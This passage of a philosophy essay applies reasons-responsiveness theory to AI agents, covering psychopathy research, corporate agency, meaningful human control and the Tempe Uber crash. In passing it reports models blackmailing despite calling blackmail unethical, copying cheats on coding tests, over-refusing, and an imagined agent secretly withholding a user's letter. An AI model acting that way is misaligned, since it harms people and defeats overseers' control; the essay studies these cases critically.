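A similar doubt could arise about a machine. Suppose an agent often judges that it should refuse a request and then carries it out anyway, as some models did in the experiments on moral pressure. Its developers add a component that reads its judgement and forces its conduct to match. The agent knows about the component and accepts it as part of how it works. The combined process now responds to moral reasons, and the agent has arguably taken responsibility for it. Yet when the component forces a refusal, one may doubt that the *agent* is guiding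 what happens.

Ovenden's conclusion depends on the assumption that guidance control means actually guiding an action. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the component is part of the agent's mechanism, as a habit of counting to ten is part of how an irritable person controls his temper. This reply seems reasonable if the component only carries out the agent's judgements, but not if it sometimes substitutes its own.

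### What is left without the belief about blame

Fischer says he is willing to consider dropping the second condition and keeping the other two, which would allow Phil to be responsible. He thinks this change, which Carl Ginet had independently suggested, would also answer Eshleman. "Taking responsibility" would then be a technical term for seeing, on suitable evidence, that one's choices and actions have effects. Fischer admits that this is not what people ordinarily mean by the phrase.

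The change would remove much of the difficulty for machines. The two models that leaked the patient's records would get the same verdict, whatever their developers had trained them to think about blame. A model could own its mechanism even if it were unsure whether anyone may fairly blame it. The careful agent would probably meet the evidential requirement, at least for actions whose results it can observe. It would still need to represent those actions as its own, so the dispute about first-person thought would remain.

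Fischer has since gone further, saying that he could, if necessary, drop the subjective element and still hold that responsibility depends on history. An agent would then not need to see itself in any particular way, but something would still have to distinguish Mary from a woman who changed her mind about abortion in the ordinary way.

That difference would presumably lie in how each woman came by her opinions, which raises the question of whether designing a system is itself manipulation. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses the relevant capacities, such as the ability to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Mary's surgeon bypassed capacities she already had. A model's first training does not obviously do this, since no earlier agent's judgement is overridden. Retraining a finished assistant to ignore dangers it used to recognise is much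 more like what the scientists did to Judith. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller add that having a designer does not by itself rule out responsibility, provided that the designer has not fixed everything the system will do.

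## What do psychopaths, children, animals and corporations show about machines?

Many agents respond to reasons without being responsible in the way a normal adult is. Philosophers have long tested theories of responsibility on animals, young children and psychopaths, and some have argued that corporations meet the requirements for responsibility. Each has a rough counterpart among machines. A robot that learns from rewards is much like a dog, and a company may be the best precedent for an artificial agent that is responsible in its own right. Language models are harder to place, because much of what they write about right and wrong could also come from a psychopath who had learned what other people expect to hear.

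### Animals and young children

A dog wants the sausages on the kitchen table but stays on its mat because its owner is watching. If she left the room, it would take them. The dog changes its behaviour with its circumstances in a pattern anyone can understand, so it may be both receptive and reactive to some reasons. But it doesn't seem to be receptive to moral ones. It stays on its mat to avoid a scolding, and as far as we can tell, it doesn't treat the loss of its owner's dinner as a reason to leave the sausages alone.

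Fischer describes people as "deeply different" from other animals because we engage in practical reasoning and are morally responsible for what we do. List similarly holds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that animals may act on beliefs and goals but cannot judge whether their options are right or wrong.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that animals can act from moral motives that they cannot examine. A child's distress may move a dog to comfort her, and that distress is a moral reason. Fischer and Ravizza could accept this and still think it is not enough for moral responsibility. In a passage quoted in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, they look for an agent that recognises "how reasons fit together" and why one is stronger than another. The dog might have to see, for example, that a stranger's distress matters too.

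A delivery robot might learn to avoid pedestrians because its developers penalise collisions. It responds to obstacles, deadlines and a low battery. But if the developers had set the same penalty for hitting a traffic cone as for hitting a toddler, it would have learned to take the same care around both. Like the dog, it reacts to reasons of a kind but does not meet the requirement of moral receptivity.

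Babies fail it too, but children start to meet it early. In an experiment called the moral/conventional task, psychologists describe a wrongful act and ask whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013), children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting would still be wrong.

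A three-year-old therefore seems to recognise some moral reasons but misses many others, and she is still learning to see herself as a fair target of blame. Her parents may reasonably blame her a little for hitting her brother, but not for repeating a secret that makes her aunt lose a job. The council's model, which recognised a tenant's needs but not a visiting baby's, is partially receptive in the same way. The child will probably grow out of this, but the model will keep missing the same reasons until somebody retrains it or changes its instructions.

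### Do psychopaths recognise moral reasons?

Psychologists identify psychopathy by traits such as superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness and a profound lack of empathy and remorse. Psychopaths can say that murder is wrong, but researchers disagree about whether psychopaths recognise a moral reason not to kill or only know that other people condemn killing.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that a small group of psychopaths in prison could not reliably tell moral from conventional rules. They treated conventional rules as moral ones, saying that breaking almost any rule was wrong, whoever allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to seem reformed, but he attributed their underlying confusion to a lack of empathy. Someone unmoved by suffering might think that hurting a person and parking on a double yellow line are both wrong only because they are against the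 rules.

Later studies only partly supported him. Levy describes a 2010 study in which adolescent offenders with psychopathic traits could distinguish the two kinds of rule, but did not reliably use whether an authority could permit the act to do it. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) reports a test of 109 prisoners. To remove the incentive to condemn everything, the researchers told the prisoners that half of the listed acts were wrong whatever the rules. With this instruction, total psychopathy scores did not predict how well prisoners sorted the acts, though some components of the score did.

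Levy objects that the new instructions in effect asked prisoners what most people would think was wrong, whereas Blair had asked what they themselves thought. An anthropologist can say what a community thinks is wrong even if she rejects its morality. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, as we would expect if prisoners were working out how other people use moral words.

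Studies of people outside prison also distinguish knowing that something is wrong from caring about it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered moral dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would cause harm for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment in which some people gave their own view and others gave what they thought was society's. The results suggest that psychopathy affects both personal standards and the understanding of what society condemns.

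Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped run the 2012 experiment, has since used a test that is harder to fake. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he explains that a word such as "murder" normally triggers a negative response in under a second. Prisoners high in psychopathy had a weak or absent response to moral wrongs, but a normal one to other unpleasant things. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them.

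The evidence no longer supports the simple claim that psychopaths cannot tell moral rules from conventional ones. But a person can sort acts correctly without seeing a victim's pain as a reason, and the priming results suggest that some psychopaths do not see it as one.

### Are psychopaths responsible?

Under Fischer and Ravizza's standard, some psychopaths lack guidance control and others can have it. A psychopath who knows only what others expect is not receptive to moral reasons, so he lacks guidance control over a robbery however carefully he plans it. Glenn, Focquaert and Raine (2015) reach this conclusion, and they think the theory implies that psychopaths have reduced responsibility or none. A psychopath who sees that his victim's pain counts against the robbery, but doesn't care, can meet the standard if he would react to some other reason, such as a police car outside.

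*Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues against the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", using the case of a psychopath who recognises moral reasons but isn't motivated by them. If psychopaths have separate systems for recognising different kinds of reason, they may also have separate systems for acting on them. A man who would stop for the police might then still be unable to stop for his victim. The article argues that Fischer and Ravizza's earlier answers rely on *internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If internalism is true, the man doesn't recognise the moral reason at all, and the case is no threat to their theory, but many philosophers reject internalism.

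Others would blame both men. According to *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, some theorists think a general capacity for practical reasoning is enough for responsibility, while others also require a grasp of moral reasons. Dana Nelkin argues that psychopaths are not even cruel, because they lack moral competence. Talbert (2021) replies in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* that blame does not require moral competence. A psychopath acts deliberately, on his own judgements about reasons, and in doing so he can treat his victim's suffering as unimportant. Many victims would think this enough to justify resentment.

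Levy answers with the example of a psychopath who lives in a slave-owning society and refuses to help catch a runaway slave. We would not blame him for breaking that community's rule, which is not a moral one. But he sees no difference between that rule and the rule against murder, so Levy thinks he deserves much less blame for murder than other people do. This argument is persuasive if the psychopath cannot see the difference, but it has no force if he sees it and does not care.

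### Is a language model in the same position?

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on ten scenarios from psychopathy research, including a robbery at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked GPT-4 and philosophy students to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the best of the students' answers. Without knowing the source of each explanation, 286 American adults rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, fair and trustworthy overall than the students'.

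This shows that even a 2023 model could discuss morality fluently, but a clever psychopath might do just as well. Levy's point about the anthropologist applies especially to language models, because they are first trained to predict what people write. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence of "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

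Sinnott-Armstrong's priming test would not help much, because a language model would probably pass it simply because "murder" appears near other negative words in its training text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that models represent different kinds of moral concern separately, but that the relations between these representations reflect the statistics of the text. In a person, an automatic negative reaction to murder is evidence of a moral attitude because it is hard to acquire just by learning how people talk, whereas a model can acquire the association that way.

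Some models also resemble Blair's prisoners in treating too many rules as binding. In the experiments on blind refusal, they usually refused to help people get around bad rules, though less often than they refused with fair ones. Blair thought the prisoners wanted to look good, but training that rewards caution could produce a similar result in models without any such wish.

We can test whether a model recognises harm or only disapproval by varying the two separately. Suppose an agent that plans shifts for a care home could save money by leaving a confused resident without a carer at night. In some versions this puts her in danger, and in others a relative is staying with her. In half the versions of each kind, the manager adds that the family, staff and inspectors have no objection. An agent that arranges cover only when somebody would object is like the first kind of psychopath. If it arranges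 cover whenever she is in danger, whether or not anyone objects, it is treating the danger as a reason.

This applies the moral/conventional task to conduct. The experiments on cheating among agents come close to it, because most agents copied what others had got away with and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. But an authority can permit some shortcuts, so cheating on a coding test is a less clear case than endangering a resident.

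A model that writes that blackmail is unethical and then blackmails someone looks more like the second kind of psychopath, who sees the reason and disregards it. An internalist would say that the model never recognised the reason. If the internalist is right, we could not test moral receptivity separately from conduct, and Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between recognising moral reasons and reacting to them would be much less useful for machines.

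Levy's second argument for excusing psychopaths applies less well to machines. Many psychopaths are bad at imagining their own futures, and he thinks this prevents them from understanding that other people have plans for their lives. One who had robbed elderly women said that they "got their money's worth". A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations also has no long-term plans. But people seem to use the same capacity to think about their own plans and other people's, and a chatbot need not, so it may still represent other people's plans in detail.

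### Corporations

If a company can have guidance control, the theory is not limited to beings with brains. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, argues that some companies can act freely. Her opponents think of a company as a puppet controlled by outside forces. Hess replies that a company can have its own "rational point of view", a set of commitments that both shapes and is shaped by its members' work. The members need not share these commitments or even know about them.

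A company can form such commitments when its managers explicitly decide on them, when departments each settle part of a question without anyone considering the whole, or when habits develop that nobody planned. Hess argues that when a company acts from its own commitments, it acts from its own reasons-responsive mechanism.

Hess's example is ACME, a company with good environmental habits that starts doing something destructive. Costs and complaints accumulate, different employees respond to them, and the company eventually returns to its old standards. Hess says that if an employee notices the damage but does nothing, the employee has discovered it but ACME has not.

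List gives another reason to distinguish a company's response from its members'. A group's view on an issue need not follow from its members' views on that issue. Suppose three directors will close a plant only if its fumes harm the neighbours and no filter can prevent the harm.

| Director | Do the fumes harm the neighbours? | Is a filter useless? | Close the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
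| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the first two questions and acts on the answers, it closes the plant for the neighbours' sake, although two of the three directors oppose closing it.

List regards group agents as a special case of AI whose "hardware" is social instead of electronic. He thinks well-organised companies can meet the conditions for being held responsible, partly through ethics committees and compliance departments, and he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not do the same. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) includes a lecture by Hess whose title similarly calls organisational structure an "AI technology".

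Ownership is more doubtful. Hess says that imposing a belief on a company against its existing commitments is like brainwashing or hypnosis. She adds that new chief executives usually make changes gradually and take those commitments into account. Retraining an assistant can be much more abrupt. Ownership also requires a company to see itself as a fair target of blame, and critics doubt that it could feel guilt. Björnsson and Hess argue that companies can have states that function as guilt does, which would be enough if the reactive attitudes do not require feelings.

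### Is the responsiveness borrowed?

A company's sensitivity to moral reasons may seem to belong to its employees. If ACME's employees all lost their moral sense overnight, the company would still have its written policies, but it would apply them much as the bank's program applies its lending limit. List grants that an organisation may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do, but he replies that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds, however it does so.

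In one respect, this reply is stronger for a model than for a company, because people make up a company but only cause a model to be as it is. The people whose writing trained a model take no part in producing its answers, and it would give the same answers if they had all died. Its relation to them is more like a child's to her parents than ACME's to its staff.

However, List also notes that if companies can respond to moral reasons only through their human members, an AI system, which has no such members, would need some other mechanism. Someone who thinks that only human beings can recognise moral reasons could therefore accept that ACME really does respond to them, through its members, but regard the model as only imitating this. The care-home test is relevant to this dispute because if an agent protects the resident in situations that no human writer described and that nobody present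 objects to, it is no longer just repeating or obeying people, wherever its ability came from.

The table applies Fischer and Ravizza's requirements to each case. Under reactivity, a response to any sufficient reason counts, moral or not.

| Case | Receptivity to moral reasons | Reactivity | Ownership | Similar machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Fails | Met | Fails | Robot that learns from rewards |
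| Three-year-old | Partly met | Met | Still developing | Council's model, for receptivity only |
| Psychopath who knows only what others expect | Fails | Met | Unclear | Model that tracks only disapproval |
| Psychopath who sees moral reasons but does not care | Met | Met | Possibly met | Agent that calls blackmail unethical and commits it |
| Well-organised company | Met, perhaps through its members | Met | Disputed | Agent with lasting commitments that it can revise |

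## Can guidance control belong to people and machines together?

The most influential use of Fischer and Ravizza's theory in AI ethics concerns the control people need over what a machine does, and does not treat the machine itself as responsible. On this approach, a car's software can be part of the mechanism through which a person acts, much as her own practical reasoning is. She can then be responsible for what the car does if she and the car together respond to moral reasons.

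*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed the approach for a debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Having a person involved isn't enough, because she might only press a button when a light goes on, with no way of telling whether she should.

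### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn reasons-responsiveness into a condition they call *tracking*. The whole system, including its human operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a drone to tell her whether there are children near a target. The drone tracks this fact if it would report children when, and only when, they were there. It must also act on her reasons, so if the children's presence removes her reason to attack, the attack must not go ahead.

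They turn the ownership condition into *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly react to her because of those effects. Philosophers already used the word "tracing" for blaming a drunk man for what he does because he chose to drink. Here responsibility can lead back from a machine's behaviour to a person's decision.

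| | Fischer and Ravizza | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|
| What must respond to reasons | The mechanism behind the agent's action | People and machines together, in their surroundings |
| Which reasons | Reasons that apply to the agent, some of them moral | The relevant moral reasons of users, designers, lawmakers or others |
| How responsive | Recognises reasons in an understandable pattern and reacts to at least one | Responds reliably enough for the purpose |
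| Who must own the mechanism | The agent who acts | At least one person who designs or uses the system |
| What the owner must understand | That her choices have effects and she is a fair target of blame | What the system can do, and that she is a fair target of blame |

Tracking is stricter than moderate reasons-responsiveness because it has a different purpose. Reacting to one sufficient reason may be enough to make a person blameworthy, but a car that would brake for only one pedestrian in a thousand should not be on the road. Tracing also requires more knowledge than ownership does, because someone must understand the car's limits.

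The biggest change from Fischer's account is that the owner of a mechanism need not be the one who acts. For Fischer, people come to own a mechanism by seeing *themselves* in a certain way. An engineer who accepts responsibility for a car she never sits in has a different relation to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeal to the controversial theory that a person's mind can extend into her tools, but their conditions can be good rules for designing machines even if the theory is wrong.

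The tracing condition requires one person to both understand a system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commander is responsible for using it. The commander accepts responsibility but badly overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control, even though everyone means well.

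### A car with two drivers

A dual-mode car can be driven by a person or by software. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) uses such cars to work out whose reasons a system should track. The paper orders reasons by how closely each influences what the car does. An intention to steer right is *proximal*. A plan to get home safely is more *distal*, and traffic laws and social norms are more distal still.

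In 2016, a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded well to his proximal intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it failed to respond to his intention to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, or slow down and pull over when he failed to react to its warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control. This makes sense if a person can have control without steering the car herself. For example, a passenger who tells a good taxi driver to take her home has more control over whether she gets there than she would if she drove a car with faulty brakes.

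They sketch a simple rule for designers. The car should act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and otherwise follow the most proximal reason that remains. In their example, Lucy insists on driving herself home in thick fog and cannot see a wrecked car ahead. She would keep going straight, but her car steers round the wreck because hitting it would defeat her plan to get home safely.

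The rule works for Lucy, but a distal reason is not always better. Suppose a man has planned for weeks to ram his neighbour's fence and, at the last moment, wants to brake. If the car tracked only his reasons, it would follow his plan and ignore the brake. It would stop only if it also gave priority to the law against damaging other people's property. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that other rules are possible, and that people must decide on moral grounds which reasons a car should track.

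### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following sequence.

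| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| Between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds | The software also classified her as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and did not correctly predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a collision was imminent, but its design ruled out emergency braking just to soften an impact |
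| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver began to steer left |

The software responded to many things, including the route and the junction ahead. The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph as it approached Herzberg, but only because it was about to turn right, and it would have done the same on an empty road. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), investigators found that the system's design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

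Everyone involved had a reason to avoid hitting Herzberg, but neither the software nor the safety driver acted on it in time, so the tracking condition clearly failed. The condition applies to the car and driver together, so they could have met it even with poor software. The car detected her from roughly 100 metres away, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

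The safety driver could brake and steer throughout, so she had regulative control over whether the car stopped, at least until the last moments. She also had guidance control over watching her phone instead of the road, if she met Fischer's ordinary conditions. Prosecutors originally charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

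It is harder to say whether the tracing condition failed. The NTSB found that the safety driver's experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash, which suggests that she could understand the system's limits and her own role. But Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that a company cannot satisfy the condition just by naming the safety driver as responsible. The driver must also have suitable training, and the system must make the job feasible.

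Uber had made the driver's job harder. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking at their phones. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

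The tracing condition therefore seems to have been only partly met. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose that a person's responsibility should match both their ability and their authority to control the system. The safety driver could brake but, as far as the findings show, had no authority over staffing or the braking software. Uber's managers had that authority. Since the company expected its experimental software to fail sometimes, they were also in a position to understand the danger.

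After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and restored Volvo's automatic braking. It told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. These changes make the car and its operators together more likely to respond to someone crossing the road, whoever was to blame for Herzberg's death.

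### Which reasons should the system track?

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reasons" could mean either motivating reasons or normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. This is her motivating reason, but if it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella.

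Whether a car tracks its driver's motivating or normative reasons can matter a great deal. Suppose a driver decides to turn left because she believes the street is empty, but there is a cyclist in it. A car that tracks her motivating reason turns left, while one that tracks her normative reasons waits. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires tracking normative reasons, because the theories behind the concept require it. A manipulated person, for example, still acts on beliefs and desires, but she lacks control because she no longer responds to the good reasons she has.

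This criticism is right about the later literature, which often treats reasons as intentions or plans. It is less damaging to the original account, which already requires a system to track facts as well as people's reasons. Veluwenkamp also thinks the proximity scale remains useful, since normative reasons can be proximal or distal too.

But requiring a system to track normative reasons also creates a problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They say that the weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are bad, and that she is to blame. If the weapon had to track normative reasons, it would fail the tracking condition, so she would lack meaningful control and would seem to be excused.

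Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a solution, because it allows that people who knowingly do wrong can still have guidance control. The commander could recognise the reasons against the attack, and to act on them she only had to leave the weapon switched off. She and the weapon together therefore had the capacity to respond to those reasons, through her decision whether to launch.

Veluwenkamp also argues that the framework conflicts with moral theories on which everyone has the same reasons, including many versions of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of actions matter. If the driver, the manufacturer and a passer-by all have the same reasons, a car that tracks one person's reasons tracks everyone's, so tracking cannot help us tell who is responsible.

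Kozlovski raises the different problem that reasons do not always favour a single option. Suppose a hiring system compares an experienced applicant with an inventive one, and neither is better overall. The system could choose either and still respond to every reason, so those reasons don't explain its choice. This need not defeat the tracking condition, which could require only that the system avoid options the reasons rule out. Someone still has to take responsibility for how the system breaks ties, just as, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a person who decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result.

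### Gaps in responsibility and gaps in control

Much of this work aims to prevent *responsibility gaps*, cases in which a machine does something that calls for blame but no human can be blamed for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that such gaps exist. They argue that some of the supposed cases are accidents, for which blame is out of place, and that in others someone is indirectly to blame because of an earlier choice, like the man who chose to drink.

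They think the real danger is a *control gap*, a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Uber's software had causal control over a heavy car but could not respond properly to a person crossing outside a crosswalk. That gap existed throughout the 19 minutes the software had been driving, and would have existed even if nobody had stepped into the road.

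Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people have a duty to close control gaps until the risk is acceptable. They suggest four methods:

- making the machine a moral agent
- giving humans meaningful control over it
- safety engineering
- social control

This is a more practical aim than finding someone to blame, because it applies before anyone is hurt. But a critic could accept that control gaps matter more and still doubt that someone's earlier choice always explains why blame seems appropriate.

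Blame is especially hard to assign when many people contribute. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, discuss three people who each pour a substance into a lake without knowing about the others. Any two portions are enough to poison it. On Fischer and Ravizza's test for responsibility for outcomes, none of the three is responsible, because the other two would have poisoned the lake anyway. Van de Poel and Sand find this plainly wrong. They suggest it may be enough that the person's action would have made a difference in some possible situation. The same reasoning would apply to three teams that each skip a safety check, if any two missing checks would cause a crash.

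Van de Poel and Sand also argue that people can reasonably take responsibility for something before they control it. They mean forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to see to it that something happens, which differs from Fischer's idea of taking responsibility for one's own mechanism. For example, an engineer who notices that nobody has checked how a car treats people outside crosswalks might make the check her job, then seek the data and authority she needs. By contrast, a company might make a safety driver responsible without giving her such authority.

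### Partner or instrument?

Sven Nyholm argues that current AI systems have *supervised agency*, because they pursue goals under rules while someone with authority can stop them. He sees this as a form of collaboration between people and machines, so he thinks we should look to theories of shared responsibility to decide who is responsible for the results.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that these systems are supervised agents but denies that they collaborate with us. He argues that they lack the capacities that acting together requires, and that people use them as instruments. An instrument can be a simple agent. If a farmer sends his dog to drive a neighbour's sheep into a river, the dog pursues a goal under supervision, but the farmer is responsible because he used the dog.

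Both views hold humans responsible for what current machines do. Köhler's view seems to fit the Tempe car better, since the car shared no plan with its safety driver. It is less obviously right about today's language-model agents, which can discuss a plan, ask what a user meant and object to a step. But even if such an agent collaborates, that alone doesn't mean it shares the blame. If an adult and a small child carry a piano together and drop it, only the adult is responsible.

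### Overseeing an agent in advance

A safety driver has only one car to watch, but an AI agent may take dozens of small actions an hour, and approving each one could take a person as much work as doing the job herself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research leader whose agent answers her emails, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. If she reviews its overall behaviour only once a month, she may discover too late that it has been offending her collaborators.

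They propose that she set a *normative agenda* before the agent starts, with rules, limits, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects the agent's records and revises the agenda. In terms of the proximity scale, the agent tracks her distal reasons, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, without her having to form an intention about every email.

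Suppose the agent sends an unpublished result to a journalist. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, each of which points to a different place to look for responsibility:

- *Specification*: she never included confidentiality in the agenda.
- *Translation*: she included it, but the software turned it into a rule about attachments only.
- *Compliance*: the agent had the correct rule and broke it.
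- *Inspection*: the records showed an earlier leak, and she overlooked it.

Baum and colleagues hold that in all four cases she must *answer* for what happened, by explaining and justifying her part in it, even if she was not at fault. She owes this because she could have taken precautions earlier. This duty is weaker than blame, and it can apply even if she had no guidance control over that particular email. The proposal ensures that there is someone to ask, but not that her answer would help the person harmed. Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that an agenda may create an illusion of control.

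Compliance failures are the most serious threat to the proposal. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, direct instructions reduced blackmail but did not end it. An agenda controls an agent only if the agent reliably follows it even when other considerations favor acting differently. The person's control therefore depends on how the machine itself responds to reasons, a question the tracking condition had seemed to let us avoid.

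### When the user's aim is wrong

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to write to an elderly tenant, falsely, that her building is about to be demolished, because he wants to frighten her into leaving. He also wants a second letter ending another tenant's lease in the week of her husband's funeral. This letter is lawful but cruel, because he could easily wait a month.

| What the agent responds to | The false letter | The cruel letter |
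|---|---|---|
| The landlord's wishes | Sends it | Sends it |
| The landlord's wishes, within the law | Refuses | Sends it |
| The tenants' needs, as moral reasons | Refuses | Objects or refuses |

An agent that tracks only the landlord's wishes is under his meaningful control if he understands what it can do and accepts that others may blame him. He is then responsible for both letters, just as the commander is responsible for her attack. The developer may also be to blame for selling an agent that would obviously help with fraud. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad aims.

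An agent that also tracks the law resembles the car that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine for John, who passes the scene of an accident on his way home. He knows he should help but doesn't feel like it. When he tries to drive on, the car takes control, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. It puts society's rule about rescue ahead of his plan to go home. Because John tried to drive on, he deserves little credit for stopping, and if the stop goes wrong, the people who chose that rule and built it into the car have to answer for it.

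An agent that responds directly to the tenants' needs would do best in this example. But it might also act on a moral reason that no user, developer or lawmaker had considered. On the original account, a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour traces back to some human's understanding, however well the system responds to reasons. An agent that comes closer to having guidance control of its own could therefore move further from its user's control.

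Its developers could reply that they wanted it to treat people decently, so it still tracks *their* distal reasons even when it surprises them. This reply is good if they understood roughly how it would judge such cases and accepted responsibility for its judgement, but much weaker if they only hoped it would judge well.

The agent may also judge wrongly. Suppose the landlord truthfully writes that a tenant must leave at once because her boiler is leaking fumes. The agent suspects another trick and withholds the letter without telling him, and the tenant falls ill. The landlord is hardly to blame if he reasonably believed that the agent had sent the letter. The developers must answer for giving the agent the power to withhold it. The agent itself would be responsible only if it met Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, including ownership.

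It would be much safer for the agent to refuse openly. The landlord could then phone the tenant about the fumes himself. He could also write the fraudulent letter himself, and he alone would be responsible for sending it.
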